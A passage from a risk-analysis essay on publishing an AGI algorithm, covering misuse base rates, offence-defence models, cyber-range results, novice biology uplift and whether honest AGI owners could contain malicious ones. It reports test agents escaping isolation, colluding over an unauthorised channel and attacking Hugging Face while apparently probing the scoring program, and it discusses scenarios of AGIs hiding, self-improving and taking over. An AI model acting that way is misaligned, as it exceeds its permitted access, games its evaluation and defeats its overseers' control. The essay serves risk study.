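Most of the misuse in these counts is far less serious than trying to kill thousands of people, and very few people have tried to do that with biological weapons. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in Oregon, which made 751 people ill but killed nobody. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, without any known deaths. It later killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory. Bostrom adds that al-Qaeda sought biological weapons and would probably have used them.

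These three known attackers could imply very different rates, depending on whom they are compared with. Three attackers since 1984 is about one per hundred billion person-years, but most people had no means of carrying out such an attack. If Sotos's 180,000 scientists all had the skill throughout the 25 years after 2001, and Ivins was the only attacker among them, the rate was one per 4.5 million person-years, about 20,000 times higher. With 5,000 owners, the first rate would mean one attacker every 20 million years, and the second would mean one every 900 years.

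Neither rate can be used for AGI owners. The low rate comes from a population that includes people who might have attacked if they had known how. The high rate comes from people whom universities and laboratories had trained and often vetted, and it rests on a single case when there could easily have been none or four. The anthrax letters killed five people, so even the high rate is not a rate of mass killing.

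### Intent and competence

The number of attacks depends on how many people want to attack and what fraction of them can. If one person in a million wants to attack and 1% of those people can, then one person in a hundred million is an attacker. If an AGI raised that 1% to 50%, there would be fifty times as many attackers, even with no increase in the number of people who want to attack.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) divides competence into technical skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang draws on research that treats *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people get from practice rather than documents, as one of the main limits on weapons programmes. Aum had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. An AGI could supply most of the technical skill and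 written knowledge, and copies of it could do some of the work of a staff. A biological attack would still require a laboratory and materials, but an attack on computers might require little more than the AGI itself.

The price of training also affects which malicious people can become owners. A training run that costs a few thousand dollars is in Zhang's second-lowest range for money, and a lone extremist could afford it. One that costs a few million is in the second-highest range. An organisation with that much money usually has many members, any of whom might refuse to take part or go to the police. Expensive training may therefore reduce the malicious share as well as the number of owners, though it would be much less of an obstacle to a state or a rich criminal group.

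Today's tools can also fail malicious users. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, removing safeguards from the largest open models is uncertain and can make them perform worse. The same analysis distinguishes whether a model will answer a terrorist's question from its *uplift*, which is how much the answer adds to what the terrorist could have found without it. Someone training an AGI would not have to remove safeguards, so current failures may understate how capable future owners would be.

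### Stolen systems and states

The malicious share leaves out systems that attackers take from honest owners. If *h* is the chance that an attacker takes over a given honest owner's system, the expected number of systems in malicious hands is

N × s + N × (1 − s) × h.

If there are 5,000 owners, 0.01% of them are malicious, and each system has a 1% chance of being stolen, then the expected number of systems used maliciously is 0.5 from malicious owners and about 50 from theft. Theft could therefore lead to about a hundred times as many malicious systems as malicious ownership, and a thief would not need to have trained a system.

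SentinelLABS found weaknesses that would make such takeovers possible today. A stranger could send work to the exposed machines without a password, leaving the owner to pay for the electricity. Nearly half the machines were set up so that the model could run code or operate other software. About 23,000 were online consistently enough to be dependable targets. SentinelLABS counted exposed machines, not machines that attackers had used. People would probably guard an AGI more carefully than a hobby project, but thieves would also try harder to get one. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network for almost a fifth of the machines, so after an attack it might be hard to tell a malicious owner from the victim of a theft.

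States need separate treatment because their behaviour depends more on incentives than on how common murderous personalities are. Bostrom pointed out that a technology that made striking first safe and profitable could tempt ordinary leaders to do it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is partly because of the threat of retaliation, so it doesn't show what states would do with a weapon that couldn't be traced to them. Governments may also disagree about what counts as malicious, since a state that attacks a rival's power grid may call it defence. And a single hostile state could have more computing power than all the small owners combined.

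### Careless owners

A careless owner means no harm but may cause it anyway. Examples include Alexander's Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests to finish first, and an owner who leaves a system open to strangers. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS found about 870 exposed machines for every one with the "uncensored" template. The ratio is only a rough guide, because some owners may have opened their machines on purpose and the scan could not detect most kinds of malice. But it suggests that carelessness is far more common than open hostility to safeguards.

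A careless owner is less likely than a malicious one to cause serious harm, because nobody is trying to bring it about. If *c* is the careless share, and *q_m* and *q_c* are the chances that a malicious and a careless owner cause serious harm, the expected number of owners who cause it is

N × (s × q_m + c × q_c).

Suppose that 0.01% of 5,000 owners are malicious and each has a 50% chance of causing serious harm, while 10% are careless and each has a 0.1% chance. The expected number of owners who cause serious harm would be 0.25 among the malicious and 0.5 among the careless. These figures are invented, but they show how accidents could outnumber attacks even when each careless owner is 500 times less dangerous. Sotos counted folly, ineptitude and unsafe design in *P* along with hatred and greed, so his *P* can't be read as a rate of malice. Better alignment would reduce *q_c*, the chance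 that a careless owner causes serious harm, but careless owners could still leave their systems open to thieves.

Some owners are hard to classify. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that used models without proper safeguards, including one that reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Someone who rents out an AGI without proper safeguards may not intend any particular harm, or even know what the customers are doing. If one customer in a thousand wanted to do serious harm, an owner with 14,000 customers would be serving 14 such people but would count as only one careless owner in the formula.

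## Attack and defence in computer security and biology

How much harm a malicious owner can do depends on the target's defences as well as on the owner's AGI. Publishing the algorithm strengthens both, because the people under attack can train systems too. The *offence-defence balance*, an idea from the study of war, compares what attackers and defenders must spend. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defence has the advantage.

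The balance between attack and defence varies greatly between fields. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, but after more than forty years nobody has produced a vaccine against HIV.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) pointed out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that a single ratio assumes the balance stays the same as both sides spend more. If $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, the ratio implies that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, which is often false. For example, a wall along half a border hardly hinders an attacker who can walk round the end, but a wall along the whole border costs only twice as much and may stop the attacker altogether.

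They therefore treat the expected success of an attack as a function of two amounts, the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*, and measure the balance as

R(D) = D / A_min(D),

where *A_min(D)* is the least the attacker must invest to expect a chosen degree of success against *D*. The defender's investment is on top, the reverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, so a larger *R* means an easier attack.

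Their example from computer security is the *zero-day*, a software flaw that the program's developers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender finds and repairs *D* of them at random. The defender has missed a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the attacker can expect to hold

S = A × (N − D)/N

flaws that still work. With 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker ends up with 9 that work. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, the attacker has none. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

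Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. A small army can't guard a whole front, so an attacker can concentrate its forces on a gap, but a large enough army leaves no gaps. In 1944 the Allies hid where they would land, so the Germans had to spread their troops along the coast. With far more troops on both sides, the Germans could have defended every likely beach.

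The pattern does not hold everywhere. Suppose an attacker fires missiles at a warship, the ship fires one interceptor at each, and every interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two missiles get through if the attacker fires ten, and 20 get through if it fires a hundred. Larger numbers on both sides only help the attacker, because the ship probably can't block every path with interceptors. The defender gains from rising investment only if it can eventually cover every line of attack and if full cover stops the attack.

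AGI would make it easy for both sides to search harder, since each owner could set many copies to work looking for flaws. If both sides searched equally hard, the model suggests that more searching would favour attackers until each side was finding half the flaws, and defenders after that. Defence would still take a lot of work. A defender who has repaired 90 of the 100 flaws has put in nine times the effort that an attacker needs, on average, to find one that still works. Their efforts are about equal only once the defender has repaired 99.

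The model also assumes that the two sides search independently and that nobody adds new flaws. If everyone's AGI came from the same published algorithm, the systems might tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that highly optimised search tools might overlap in what they find, and showed that this overlap helps the defender. New flaws would help the attacker, and people with AGIs would probably introduce them by writing much more software, some of it carelessly.

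### When publication helps attackers

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens when both sides invest more. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) considered which side gains more from a particular piece of published knowledge. They did so after OpenAI had delayed releasing the largest versions of GPT-2 for fear that people would mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software company first and publish later. The critics said that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version to show how easy it was.

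Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments depend on facts about software that may not be true elsewhere. One is how much attackers would have learned anyway, through their own research or from each other, because publication gives them little if they already have the knowledge. Another is whether they can use it. A group benefits most if it is too weak to make the discovery itself but strong enough to apply it, which the paper calls the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Who is in this zone depends on what the developer releases. A scientific insight helps experts who nearly found it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and weights help people who can't pay for training.

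A state with a large AI laboratory might be above the zone for an AGI algorithm, because it could find the algorithm itself. A criminal group with a few good programmers would be in the middle of the zone, because it would have almost no chance of discovering the algorithm but could run published code on rented chips.

Defenders benefit only if a repair exists and can reach everyone who needs it. Software often meets both conditions, because a company can fix a flaw completely and send the fix to millions of machines over the internet. Door locks are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Defenders gain even less from knowledge of nuclear weapons, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build stronger bunkers.

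Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary habits rather than faulty code. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that no software patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe also noted that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies, which gain less than attackers from reading about a discovery because they are more likely to make it themselves. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

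They rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish anyway, because if every researcher reasons this way, everybody publishes. They wanted each researcher to ask which decision the whole field should make.

Their framework fits an AGI algorithm imperfectly, because a learning algorithm doesn't identify a particular weakness to repair the way a report of a software flaw does. Defenders benefit from the algorithm through the work that their own AGIs do. Those who never train or rent an AGI gain nothing from the publication and face more capable attackers.

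### Tests on simulated networks

The best measurements of how well AI can attack computers without human help come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks for practising attacks, called *cyber ranges*. One of these, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a small company, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps across ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

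A month later AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved the range twice as often. It had also solved Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, a better-defended network in which the designers had planted no route to the target, followed in December.

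| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

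Small differences in the table mean little. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had earlier given GPT-5.5's score as 2 of 10, and ten attempts are too few to distinguish two successes from three. The Zero Energy results are much clearer, because twelve successes in twelve attempts would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the true success rate were below 78%. The count for GPT-6 Astra comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and leaves out a twelfth run that an unrelated fault cut short.

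Zero Energy took five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The models received only the goal of obtaining the administrator's scrambled password for the research part of the network, and had to work out the rest by testing their own hypotheses and building tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

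The range was still easier to break into than a well-run company's network. It had automatic protection on each machine, but no people or AI watching for intruders and responding to them. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a set-up error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

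Progress has been faster than AISI expected. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI cautioned that it had timed few human experts on those tasks.

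Open-weight models haven't reached this level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so an open-weight model might match it between January and April 2027 if the gap stays at the four to seven months that AISI found in July. The wait could be longer for the hardest attacks. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of this work.

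Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 roughly equalled Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. This is a fair warning against reading too much into test scores. But OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own servers, where it can refuse requests and close accounts, so the launch is weak evidence of what thousands of unsupervised owners would do.

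### Organisations that are slow to defend themselves

A flaw that the defender has found still matters until someone installs the repair, a step the zero-day model leaves out. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most discussion of AI and security focuses on companies like Google, which have large security teams and respond quickly to new threats. They call the others "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and mostly spend money on defence after an attack. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication.

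Delays in repairing known flaws allowed two major attacks in 2017. Microsoft released a repair for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the attack began, but the attack still locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. The attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. The credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March and repaired most of its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Chinese state hackers got in through that application in May, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. The hackers stole the records of some 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an audit had warned Equifax about how it handled updates.

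Organisations like these often escape attack because hackers are scarce and have more profitable targets. An attack makes financial sense if

p × V > c,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what a success is worth to the attacker, and *c* is the cost of trying. If an attempt takes $10,000 of skilled labour and works one time in ten, only targets worth more than $100,000 are worth attacking. If an attempt costs $168, the price of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run, the threshold falls to about $1,700. A complete attack would cost more, since the Zero Energy models began inside the network, but a much cheaper attack would still expose many organisations that have so far been too small to bother with.

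Murphy and Stone add that AI may make attackers harder to trace, because investigators look for reused tools, working hours and other human habits. It can also shorten the time between when a flaw is announced and when it is first used in an attack. Attackers can often find the flaw by comparing the code before and after a published repair. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with such flaws within hours rather than days, which few trailing-edge organisations could do with their present staff.

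AI can speed up repair as well. Google used it to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and SQLite's developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release. But a small hospital with one overworked technician may need help installing repairs more than help finding flaws.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI unintentionally caused an attack on another company. It was testing the hacking ability of a large group of its agents (AI systems that can take actions on computers), which were supposed to stay isolated. Between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

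Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, treats the attack as a turning point. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an AI that found new flaws, escaped from its test environment and completed every stage of an attack on a working network.

The victim's investigators used open-weight models because closed ones refused to help, although safeguards had not hindered the attacking agents. To understand an attack, an investigator has to examine malicious code and the intruder's commands, and a safeguard may treat this as a request to help with hacking. A company could avoid the problem by giving known investigators special access to closed models, but it would have to arrange this before an attack.

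The incident also complicates estimates based on the number of malicious owners, because the attacking systems belonged to a large company that had a security team and no wish to harm anyone. In the scenario, thousands of less experienced owners might run similar tests on more capable systems.

### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

A biological attack requires physical work, so written tests measure only part of what an attacker would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models had first matched PhD-level experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and now exceeded them by up to 60%. It also found that models were getting better at giving support during laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing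 could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps people do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or both the internet and language models. The participants attempted a series of standard tasks resembling the work of a virology laboratory. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

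Nine successes are too few to measure the effect of AI precisely. The researchers also combined the results for the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit.

Even a modest benefit would matter in a long project if it applied at every stage. Suppose a project has five stages and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one. The novice's chance of finishing is then about 3%. If help raised the chance at each stage to 70%, the chance of finishing would be about 17%. The trial found no such rise in the number of people who finished, but it was too small to rule one out.

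The trial therefore gives some reassurance about the models of mid-2025 but much less about later ones. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The participants were also novices working for a limited time, whereas a determined group could include a trained biologist and keep trying for years.

### Whether defences can keep up with a pathogen

The main reason to fear biological attacks more than computer attacks is that some pathogens spread by themselves. If 100 people have a disease and the number of cases doubles every five days, there will be a million cases after about 66 days and 100 million after 100 days. Real outbreaks usually slow as people become immune, stay at home or follow public health measures, but the early growth can still be too fast for responses that take months to prepare.

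Almost all of the eleven months it took to develop Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine went on testing it and preparing to make it in quantity. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna had settled on the vaccine's design two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. By then more than 1.6 million people had died of the disease, according to official counts, and most of the world's population still had to wait for a dose.

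An AGI might have reduced the two days of design to a few hours, but this would hardly have changed the date of the first authorised dose. It could save more time by planning trials, analysing their results and helping to set up factories. But researchers would still have to wait to see whether trial participants fall ill, and manufacturers would still have to produce and deliver billions of doses.

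Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, but in their terms, a defender probably could not cover every line of biological attack. A separate vaccine for every possible pathogen seems out of reach, and for some, such as HIV, nobody knows how to make one. Defences that work against many pathogens, such as cleaner indoor air and good protective masks, come closer to complete cover. They can be in place before anyone knows which pathogen to expect, though equipping most buildings and people would be slow and expensive.

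But attackers face physical obstacles too. They must obtain the right materials, handle them skilfully and safely, and find a way to expose people. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that money and scientific training may not be enough. A contagious pathogen would also be hard to control and could kill the attacker's own supporters, so it is a poor weapon for anyone who wants territory or ransom.

These obstacles make an attack less likely, but they do not limit the harm once a contagious pathogen is spreading. An attacker needs to overcome them only once, on a small scale, while the defender has to protect a whole population. The reply therefore gives much more reason to expect few attempts to succeed than to feel reassured about the worst case.

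### What an AGI would change

The step from current models to AGI may be fairly small for computer attacks, because the work is already digital and current models can carry out long attacks on simulated networks by themselves. An AGI would be better at attacking networks with active defenders, and cheap training would let many more people own one without a company monitoring how they use it.

AGI might change defence more than attack. A trailing-edge organisation could use an AGI to list its machines, test repairs and install them overnight. Equifax had relied on its employees to know which software ran where. An AGI could keep that record, including the old servers that employees might forget. It could also rewrite old programs and prove mathematically that some of them are free of a given kind of flaw. The organisation would still have to pay for the system, trust it with control of the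 network, and replace equipment that can't accept updates, such as old industrial controllers.

Attackers would probably have the advantage over badly defended organisations for a time, because an attacker can start using an AGI at once, while a hospital or water company has to buy, test and approve one first. If defenders later found and repaired flaws faster than programmers added new ones, the advantage would begin to shift to the defenders as both sides increased their efforts.

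In biology, an AGI would remove more of the remaining obstacles to an attack. Current models can answer questions and suggest why an experiment failed. A system with the abilities of a human scientist could guide a novice through a long project, watching through a camera and correcting mistakes as they happened. Anyone who could follow instructions would then have access to some of the practical judgement that people now gain only through experience. An attack would still require physical work, so people who control laboratories and materials would keep some power to prevent it even after the algorithm was public.

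Computer attacks are also usually easier to recover from than pandemics. A company with good backups can rebuild its computers, but people who die in a pandemic can't be brought back. Some computer attacks could also kill people, for example by shutting down hospitals or electricity until repairs are finished. If five malicious owners each had a 1% chance of releasing a pathogen that killed millions, there would be about a 5% chance of at least one release. A 1% success rate would be low for a computer criminal, who can attack another company the next day.

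## Whether other owners could contain the malicious ones

If 0.1% of 5,000 owners were malicious, those five would face 4,995 others with AGIs of their own. Altman and Musk relied on such a majority in 2015, when they argued that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. To contain a malicious owner, the others would have to notice that somebody was preparing or carrying out an attack, and stop it before it did serious harm.

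### The case for containment

Honest owners would probably outnumber malicious ones and have most of the computing power. Large companies own most of the chips, and few of them want to destroy the societies they sell to. The performance effect adds to this advantage, because a better algorithm gives the largest gains to whoever has the most chips. An honest company could run thousands of copies to repair software, watch networks and design vaccines while a malicious owner ran only one.

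The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein make a similar argument about AGIs that pursue their own goals. Suppose each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has about a 10% chance of being safe. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share those values, and even a minority can protect people by joining coalitions, as small states do. They tentatively conclude that many AGIs would be safer than one, unless the AGIs fought one another for so long that people became casualties.

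The essay *Success without dignity* adds that alignment might be cheap and easy for systems of roughly human ability, in which case aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones. But the essay counts a system as aligned if it does what its owner intends, so an AGI that obeys a malicious owner would also be aligned.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a well-known case for containment in an interview with TIME in January 2024. The interviewer asked how he could be sure that open release would not be dangerous if attack proved easier than defence. LeCun cited a RAND Corporation study that he said had found the systems of the time did not make biological weapons easier to plan. He accepted that future systems were "a different story", and saw a choice between keeping them secret, hoping bad people wouldn't get them, and opening them so widely that progress was fast and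 bad people always trailed behind. He preferred to open them, and described the result as "my good AI against your bad AI".

LeCun said that if somebody deliberately built an AI to dominate others, smarter and better-behaved AIs would take it down, as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, and that open-source AI would end it. LeCun replied that many Americans have access to very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly.

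The reply shows that a society can survive when dangerous people are armed. But police often arrive after a shooting has started, and society survives this because one gunman can kill only so many people. That limit doesn't apply to someone who releases a contagious pathogen. LeCun's argument also depends on the good AIs being smarter than the bad ones. If everyone trains systems with the same published algorithm, that lead has to come from more chips, better data, or improvements that honest owners keep to themselves. Keeping improvements secret would depart from the openness he was defending.

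LeCun also expected to have time. He told TIME that building safe and reliable systems would be long and arduous, and that nobody would switch on a giant computer and see it take over the world the next minute. Publishing a working AGI algorithm would remove much of that time. In *On the importance of Open Source AI*, a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week in 2026, he still argued for open platforms, partly because most countries may lack the money or talent to build their own LLMs. That argument supports containment in one way, because publication would give those countries a defensive AI that no foreign company could switch off.

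### Noticing an attack in time

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) asked whether defensive AIs that obey their owners could stop a hostile AI capable of taking over the world, and concluded that the answer is uncertain. Barten later wrote in a comment that, since nobody agrees, people should plan both for attack winning and for defence winning. Their evidence is reasoning and invented cases, but these cover most of what containment would require.

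In one case, an AI that manages logistics secretly copies itself into other companies' machines. Monitoring systems detect unusual network traffic and computing use, and people disconnect the AI. They succeed because it runs inside a large consortium's network, which others monitor. But an owner who trains an AGI at home can plan an attack without sending anything over a network that someone else monitors.

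The attack itself is harder to hide, because the attacker has to go unnoticed at every step. If each of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack on a small company had a 5% chance of alerting somebody, the chance of at least one alert would be about 81%. But an alert near the end may come too late, and the chance of an alert by the tenth step would be only about 40%. Defenders would also have fewer chances to notice someone releasing a pathogen, who might need to take only one step in public.

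Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of how fast the defenders would have to be. An attacker needs a time *A* to prepare and carry out an attack, and a defender needs a time *D* to prepare a defence. If the attacker starts ahead of the defender by a time *L*, the attack succeeds when

A < L + D.

If the defender starts ahead by *L*, the attack succeeds only when

L + A < D.

Suppose an attack takes 20 days to prepare and a defence takes 30. If the attacker has a 10-day head start, the defence is ready 20 days after the attack. If the defender has a 14-day head start, the defence is ready four days before it. Publishing the algorithm reduces the attacker's head start, *L*, because many groups then build AGIs at about the same time and no attacker can get far ahead. A developer that had used the algorithm privately before publishing it could give defenders a head start.

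That head start would protect people only against attacks for which a defence can be ready in time. If a vaccine against a new pathogen took eleven months, as Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine did, a defender who was six months ahead would still be too late to stop an attacker who needed two months.

Defenders may also need time to find out who is attacking. OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, even though it could search its own records. A malicious owner would delete the records or plant false ones.

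### What the law would let defenders do

Barten and Martin give the most weight to the fact that defenders have to obey the law and attackers don't. A malicious owner's AGI can spread to other people's servers, hire helpers with stolen money and manipulate anyone who is useful. An honest owner's AGI can't do any of this without making its owner a criminal. They suggest that LeCun's good AI may not be allowed to stop the bad one. To show what a defending AGI could legally do, they compare it with five institutions people already use against human enemies.

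| If the defender acts as | It could | But |
|---|---|---|
| A private security company | Protect its clients' systems | It has few legal options beyond its clients' own servers |
| A police force | Stop someone who has broken the law | It has to wait for a crime and stay within its own state |
| An army | Act against enemies abroad | It typically can't act against its own citizens, and could start a war |
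| A security service | Act in secret at home or abroad | Other states may retaliate if they find out |
| A sovereign, meaning an AI that runs a state or closely advises its leader | Do anything the constitution allows | It might need a democratic mandate |

Most of the 4,995 honest owners would be private people and companies, so they would have at most the powers in the first row. They could repair their own machines but not break into the attacker's. If the attacker lived in another country, they would have to persuade that country's police to act.

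The law also makes deliberate attacks harder to contain than accidents, because the owner's consent matters. If an AGI goes astray against its owner's wishes, the owner can ask others to stop it. A malicious owner will refuse consent, and so will an owner who sincerely believes that their AGI should run the world.

The legal problem is probably smaller than this suggests. In many countries planning a terrorist attack is already a crime, so the police can act before the attack if they have evidence of the plan. Governments could pass laws that give defenders more freedom, but Barten and Martin warn that such laws could themselves threaten people. Many of the best defences, such as repairing software or cleaning indoor air, need no special permission. Barten and Martin also point out that defenders have advantages criminals lack, including money they can spend openly, plenty of staff, public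 trust and help from the authorities. The law becomes a serious obstacle when the only way to stop an attack is to disable the attacker's machine before the attack begins.

### Working together and trusting the defenders

A majority of honest owners can't contain anyone if each protects only itself. Suppose that finding and stopping one attacker costs $1 million and saves each of 4,995 owners an expected loss of $1,000. Together they would save about $5 million, but none would gain by paying the $1 million alone. Governments solve this problem with taxes, which fund the police and armies that LeCun mentions. Owners in nearly 200 countries have no common government, and some states might protect an attacker whose targets they dislike. Containment would be easier if a few owners were large enough to gain by paying for it themselves. A company that expected to lose $10 million would spend $1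 million to prevent the loss, even if everyone else benefited for free.

Owners would also have to trust their own AGIs. A defender that waits for a person to approve each action may be too slow, and one that acts alone needs control over networks, money or weapons. Barten and Martin note that the more powerful a defensive AI is, the more its alignment matters. If every system came from the same algorithm, a flaw in it could make most of the 4,995 defenders fail together. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) raises the possibility that AGIs with goals of their own would cooperate against people. A cautious owner would test an AGI for a long time before giving it much control, which adds to the time *D* in the model of attack and defence.

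In a comment on Barten and Martin's post, Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, called defences of this kind a stopgap that might add months or years of safety. He thought they would work against AGIs, but not against a superintelligence that could invent new weapons and strategies.

### Herd's argument that the first to strike wins

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd assumes that alignment succeeds. He argues that people will then probably build AGIs that follow their orders, since those who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. Somebody could then try a *pivotal act*, which here means an action that prevents anyone else from building an AGI. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI will be so weak that its owner would have to sabotage other projects and then monitor the whole world, which might fail or start a nuclear war. So nobody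 tries it, the number of AGIs grows, and soon they can improve themselves.

Herd then asked how long it would be before someone ordered an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Good network security wouldn't prevent this, because the AGI could build robots and factories underground, or far from Earth, and attack only when it had a weapon nobody could stop. Each owner would know that the others could do the same. Herd thought the first to attack would probably win, which would give the most vicious owner an advantage over those hoping for peace. He thought humanity might survive for a time, but not indefinitely, if a handful of governments had superintelligent systems. He asked readers to convince him he was wrong, and reported that none of their suggestions seemed workable.

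Publishing an AGI algorithm would make a pivotal act much harder, because anyone could download the algorithm. Such an act is already hard when only a few rivals are working at known locations.

One reader pointed out a conflict between two steps in Herd's argument, that the first attack wins and that a pivotal act is too difficult. If the first attack wins, the first AGI's owner could have won by attacking, so a pivotal act was possible. A later attacker should also find it difficult to win if a pivotal act is too difficult. The best answer is that an attack may be possible but would kill so many people that a decent owner wouldn't order it, which leaves someone worse to attack first. That is plausible, but it makes Herd's conclusion depend on who has the strongest systems as well as on what those systems can do.

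Herd's hidden factory also needs materials, energy and chips. A self-improving AGI might learn to make chips without the few companies that now supply them, but a malicious owner with one chip would be attempting this in secret while honest companies improved their own systems on millions of chips.

### Tyre's conditions

In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre reached a conclusion like Herd's more systematically, by asking what must be true of a war between very capable AIs for a pivotal act to be necessary. Tyre found that some way of fighting must favour either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and must also be either cheap or easy to keep secret.

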